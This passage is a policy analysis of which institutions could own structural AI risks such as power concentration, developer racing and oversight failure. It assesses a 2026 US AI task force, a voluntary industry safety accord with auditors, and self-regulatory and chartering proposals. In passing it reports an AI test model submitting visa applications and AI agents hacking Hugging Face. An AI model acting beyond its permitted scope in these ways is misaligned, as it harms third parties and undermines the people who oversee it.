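The department also lacks some of the necessary powers. The Competition and Markets Authority handles mergers and dominant companies, while the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence deal with rivalry between states. The technology department could handle AI-enabled cyberattacks well and appear to be managing "AI risk" while nobody combined the evidence on who controls the technology. Parliament would expose that gap only by asking separately who is responsible for power concentration, racing and failures of oversight.

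## Which remedies would work for AI?

In other fields, councils, catch-all mandates and named owners have each closed some gaps, but under conditions that AI only partly meets. A council and a regulator with a catch-all mandate could together help a lot with power concentration and somewhat with racing between developers, but neither would help much with governance failure. The US government's Super Intelligence Force, a council of senior officials that began work in October 2026, is an early test of whether such a council takes on structural risks when its mandate allows it to.

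### Five conditions

Five conditions seem to separate the successes from the failures in finance, workplace safety and emergency planning:

1. Officials need a measurable object. The Bank of England's committee could order banks to hold 3% capital, but the American council had only a forecast of what MetLife's distress might do.
2. An identifiable party has to be able to fix the problem, as SeaWorld could by keeping trainers away from its whales.
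3. The body needs access to data. Nobody added up AIG's promises before 2008.
4. It needs power over other agencies. Britain's committee couldn't give orders to the pensions regulator, so a danger it had examined in 2018 was still there in 2022.
5. It has to be independent of those who gain from the risk. The Office of Thrift Supervision lived on fees from the lenders it supervised.

The conditions come from the cases they explain, so their fit with those cases is unsurprising. They are also more useful for explaining why a remedy would fail than for predicting that one would succeed, because the Federal Reserve met most of them before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and still acted too slowly.

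### How the remedies score

The table gives one point for each condition. It assumes that a legislature has written the risk into the body's mandate, which no existing catch-all law does for these three risks. The council consists of agency heads who can give some orders to agencies. The catch-all mandate belongs to an independent regulator that can compel companies to answer questions, and the named owner is a government department, as in Britain.

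| Risk | Remedy | Conditions met | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power concentration | Council | 3 (object, party, power) | Members have little data on who depends on which supplier, and some want a strong national AI industry |
| Power concentration | Catch-all mandate | 4 (object, party, data, independence) | The regulator can't make a defence ministry change supplier |
| Power concentration | Named owner | 2 (object, party) | The department can't compel data or direct the competition authority, and it wants AI companies to invest |
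| Competitive dynamics | Council | 2 (object, power) | No single company causes a race; members can't demand test records and may want their country to win |
| Competitive dynamics | Catch-all mandate | 3 (object, data, independence) | No single company causes a race; the regulator has no say over agencies that encourage it |
| Competitive dynamics | Named owner | 1 (object) | As for the council, and the department can't direct other agencies |
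| Governance failure | Council | 2 (party, power) | Nobody has agreed how slow is too slow; members would have to judge themselves and could withhold embarrassing records |
| Governance failure | Catch-all mandate | 1 (party) | The regulator's powers apply to companies, and it may be the body that is failing |
| Governance failure | Named owner | 1 (party) | The department would have to report its own failure |

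Only parts of the risks can be measured, such as how many hospitals rely on one AI supplier or how many days a developer spends on safety tests. The scores are also judgements, and the conditions don't matter equally. Independence probably matters most, because a body that benefits from a risk has little reason to use its other advantages.

A council and a regulator would be stronger together than either would be alone. They would meet all five conditions for power concentration and four of the five for competitive dynamics. Competitive dynamics lack an identifiable party, but that matters less if the regulator can write a rule for every developer instead of pursuing one. The combination would work only within one country, since neither body would have authority over a foreign government.

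Adding a council to a regulator doesn't help with governance failure, where the pair would still meet only two conditions. A public auditor such as America's GAO would do slightly better. It can name the failing agency, obtain most of its records, and report to Congress rather than the president. Congress could give the auditor something measurable to check by setting deadlines for AI regulators.

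### Who belongs to the Super Intelligence Force?

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its chair. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Riley (2026) adds in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* that the vice president and the defence and treasury secretaries will also serve, while David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice will advise from outside government.

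The charter, which Riley quotes, directs the force to plan for "SI-enabled threats to our society", a phrase that could easily include structural risks. The force must also guard against excessive regulation and regulatory capture, which the charter treats as dangers to innovation and competition. Regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its overseer, is a form of governance failure, so the charter is more explicit about that risk than the mandate of the British or American security institute. But the passage does not warn against too little regulation. Ferguson's stated worry has been about AI companies that lobby for regulation while seeking exemptions for themselves.

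### What the force has done so far

The force has so far kept to narrower work than its charter allows. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted the charter and commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the report will cover three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
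- biosecurity and dual-use applications;
- model control and accountability.

Most of this is the accidents and misuse that security institutes already study. "Accountability" could include who answers for a company's growing power, but next to "model control" it more likely means who answers when a model misbehaves. The advisers also have a stake in the outcome. Trump's March 2026 appointments to the science council included Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whose companies the force is supposed to monitor.

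*US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the meeting also set up protocols and committees. Participants discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of such incidents. Michael is building a system through which AI companies will report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Elsewhere, too, agencies have tended to take up incidents that involve a named company.

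The force is also working on jobs and consumer protection. Labour market disruption can be a structural risk, though not one of the three examined here, and consumer law can reach some products that racing made unsafe. Neither subject would require the force to examine who controls the AI industry.

On paper, the task force is better placed than most councils to get data and direct agencies. Ferguson's FTC can compel companies to answer questions, and several members run departments. The task force's report will recommend how agencies can respond better under their existing powers. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) says the report will also determine the federal government's responsibility for AI. If the report named an agency to track AI companies' power, it would do more to close the gap than anything in the American security institute's mandate. The task force has 120 days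 from the adoption of its charter, or until about mid-February 2027.

The force's main weakness is its lack of independence. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high" and has rejected a coordinated slowdown as a strategy. Someone who holds that view could sincerely regard the race as a reason to remove safeguards. Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, but consultation gives these groups no power over its conclusions.

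In November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, revealed that officials at CAISI, the American security institute, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The purpose may simply be coordination, but if the White House sees test results first and also leads the AI race, outsiders have less reason to trust it to publish unwelcome results.

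### The White House Accord's four layers

The force's main practical achievement so far is a set of deadlines for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The companies agreed on the deadlines at a meeting with the force on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

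| Layer | Its job | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
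| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | Companies "will aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The words "will aim" come from the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The dates are still useful, because a journalist can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But they are voluntary, and the accord has no enforcement mechanism, as Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Supporters disagree about how much the accord settles. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

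The layers resemble a bank's internal defences, in which managers control risks, a separate team checks them, and auditors check both. Such defences can catch a failure inside one company, but they can't show that ten banks, or most hospitals, depend on the same model. No auditor has the job of comparing the six companies.

Auditors also have a familiar conflict of interest when the companies they audit pay them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing its accounts and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a separate board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies. The accord has no such board, so a developer could replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

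The accord might help against racing if every company had to meet the same standard. But the minimum standards due in January are internal, so the six companies could each set a different one. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives called for faster model testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks, months before the company's agents hacked Hugging Face. An auditor could find a problem like this at one company, but Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" would address the cause.

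### Would a self-regulatory organisation help?

The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These meetings could grow into a self-regulatory organisation, a private body through which an industry makes and enforces its own rules. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Most brokers that deal with the public must join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the SEC must approve its rules.

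By July 2026, the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet top AI models with industry input (Bloomberg, in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Officials also circulated a draft executive order to create one, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that it went no further.

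Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects Clayton to give the six companies an implicit green light anyway. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen warns of five traps:

1. letting the companies decide what safety means and who judges it;
2. losing legitimacy with the public and with allies;
3. having no agreed procedure for national security incidents;
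4. neglecting the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download;
5. losing ground to China.

Nguyen thinks that companies left to themselves would probably measure whether AI can develop itself, how dangerous its cyber, biological and chemical abilities are, and how controllable it is. Nguyen wants civil society groups to add the harms they consider worst, such as those to children and privacy. These additions are sensible, but none concerns power or racing, and the warning about China treats the race as something to win. Even a self-regulator that avoided all five traps could therefore fail to address the three structural risks.

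Nguyen's remedy for lost legitimacy could help more. FINRA has thousands of member firms and some directors who represent the public, while the AI body would begin with six companies. Nguyen would add another class of members, including banks and health-care companies that use advanced AI, government laboratories and public interest groups. They would advise on standards but have no vote, and they could complain publicly or to a government overseer if the companies ignored them. Banks and hospitals know which AI suppliers they can't easily leave, so as members they could provide the data needed to count such dependence.

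FINRA's history shows why board votes matter. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police dealers who kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide. This practice made money for the predecessor's members as a group, at their customers' expense. The predecessor then had to give public representatives a majority on its board. In November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to let the industry hold the majority again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). AI companies might behave similarly. Those that are behind would like to restrain the leader, but all of them would gain from standards too expensive for new competitors to meet.

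Self-regulation works better where one member's mistake hurts all the others. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded a body to inspect each other's plants, because another serious accident might have shut down the whole industry. AI companies have a similar reason to police each other's hacking incidents. If antitrust law allowed it, they might also agree on minimum safety tests, which would help limit racing.

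Their agreement would need a public regulator behind it. *FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (Gruver, 2026) compares today's AI industry to the largely unregulated finance of the 1930s. Congress created the SEC in 1934 and in 1938 provided for the association that became FINRA, so the self-regulator had a public overseer from the start. *Financial Crises Teach Us* (Steele, 2026) likewise concludes from financial history that self-regulators can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Courts may also require such oversight. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a broker before the SEC could review the decision. An AI self-regulator based on an executive order would be weaker still, since the president can't make companies join without a law from Congress.

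Nguyen and two colleagues argued in July that whether such a body worked would depend on its details (the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). For structural risks, the most important details are who holds the majority and whether the overseer can reject a standard that protects incumbents.

### Boards, bills and charters

Other proposals borrow from financial regulators instead of financial self-regulation. *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board. With support from national regulators, the board would try to prevent AI crises or keep them from spreading across borders. It would deal directly with the largest technology companies, much as financial authorities deal with banks too important to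 fail, so that a company couldn't escape oversight by moving to a lenient country.

One proposed model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009. It publishes an annual list of the world's most systemically important banks, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. The United States and China both belong to the board and have banks on the list, so rivals can evidently agree to restrain their own largest companies. But the board can't compel anyone to act. Credit Suisse was on the list when it neared collapse in March 2023, and the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS instead of using the emergency plan they had prepared under the board's standards.

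The comparison with banks is weaker for AI racing than for sudden crises. When a large bank fails, its home country usually suffers first, so that country has its own reason to want the bank to hold more capital. A country whose AI companies are ahead may believe that it would lose its lead by being cautious. A Geotechnology Stability Board could still publish comparable figures on safety testing or on dependence on AI suppliers, if governments gave it the data. The board would be less independent if companies helped run it, and Bremmer and Suleyman wanted technology companies to have a place in AI governance because those companies hold so much of the power.

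Congress has considered narrower bodies. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit advanced models to an evaluation programme at the Energy Department before release. The bill lists a significant erosion of economic competition among the incidents the programme should study, which comes unusually close to assigning someone to monitor power concentration. But the programme would mainly test models, and those tests can't measure market competition. The department also promotes the use of AI in science, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

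Representative Pramila Jayapal went further in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (October 2026), proposing that AI companies be chartered. National banks already need a federal charter and are supervised under it. An AI charter could require each company to report its customers, ownership and safety tests, which would provide both an identifiable party and the data. A regulator could in principle revoke the charter, which is a stronger threat than a fine.

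None of these ideas looked close to becoming law that autumn. Duball said Congress was at an impasse and Trump opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made the recommendations of an earlier congressional AI task force obsolete.

### Would the owner have too much power?

Whoever controlled a body that could revoke a company's right to operate could punish a developer for its politics, or demand privileged access to its models in return for approval. Recent US government actions support this concern. Officials took two of Anthropic's models offline with a single letter and blacklisted the company after it refused a contract term. The power to revoke a charter would have given them another way to pressure Anthropic in both disputes.

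The danger depends largely on the body's powers. Counting the hospitals that rely on each supplier gives officials information but no control over anyone's access to AI, while choosing who may use the most capable models gives them direct influence over the technology. A body set up to monitor power concentration would need to collect information but not to control access, and a legislature could forbid it to hold models or ration their use.

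An AI regulator would need some authority, or it could only write reports. General rules are harder to abuse than orders to a single company. Britain's financial committee set one capital rule for all the largest banks, so it couldn't easily use the rule to punish a critic. An AI regulator could require every supplier above a certain size to let customers move their data elsewhere. This protection is weaker in AI than in banking, because AI has so few leading developers that an official could design a "general" rule to target one of them.

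Legislators can also divide the decision to restrict a company among several institutions. They could require one body to find that the company has become too powerful, a second to propose a remedy, and a court to approve it. Suppose, using invented figures, that each would agree to 80% of justified restrictions and 20% of abusive ones.

| | Justified restrictions that go ahead | Abusive restrictions that go ahead |
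| --- | --- | --- |
| One body decides | 80% | 20% |
| All three must agree, and decide independently | 51% | 0.8% |

Dividing the work prevents nearly all the abuse in this example, but it also blocks many restrictions that the public needs. It also takes longer, and the Google search case suggests that a company could keep its position for years in the meantime. If one president appoints and can dismiss the heads of both agencies, and the judges defer to them, the three decisions are no longer independent and the protection disappears.

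Refusing to create an owner does not prevent power from concentrating either. It leaves power with the companies and with the officials who already control export licences and military contracts. The objection is therefore a good reason to separate an AI regulator's powers and subject them to review, but not to leave the risks without an owner.

The case for oversight from outside the executive branch is most persuasive when the government itself is gaining unchecked power. A council that reports to the president can't credibly be responsible for overseeing that risk, however many agencies belong to it. An auditor that works for the legislature, such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is a better choice. GAO's head serves a single 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss them. The office could report every year on which AI systems the government uses, who controls them and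 which checks officials have removed. It couldn't order anyone to restore those checks, so the result would depend on whether Congress was willing to act on the reports.
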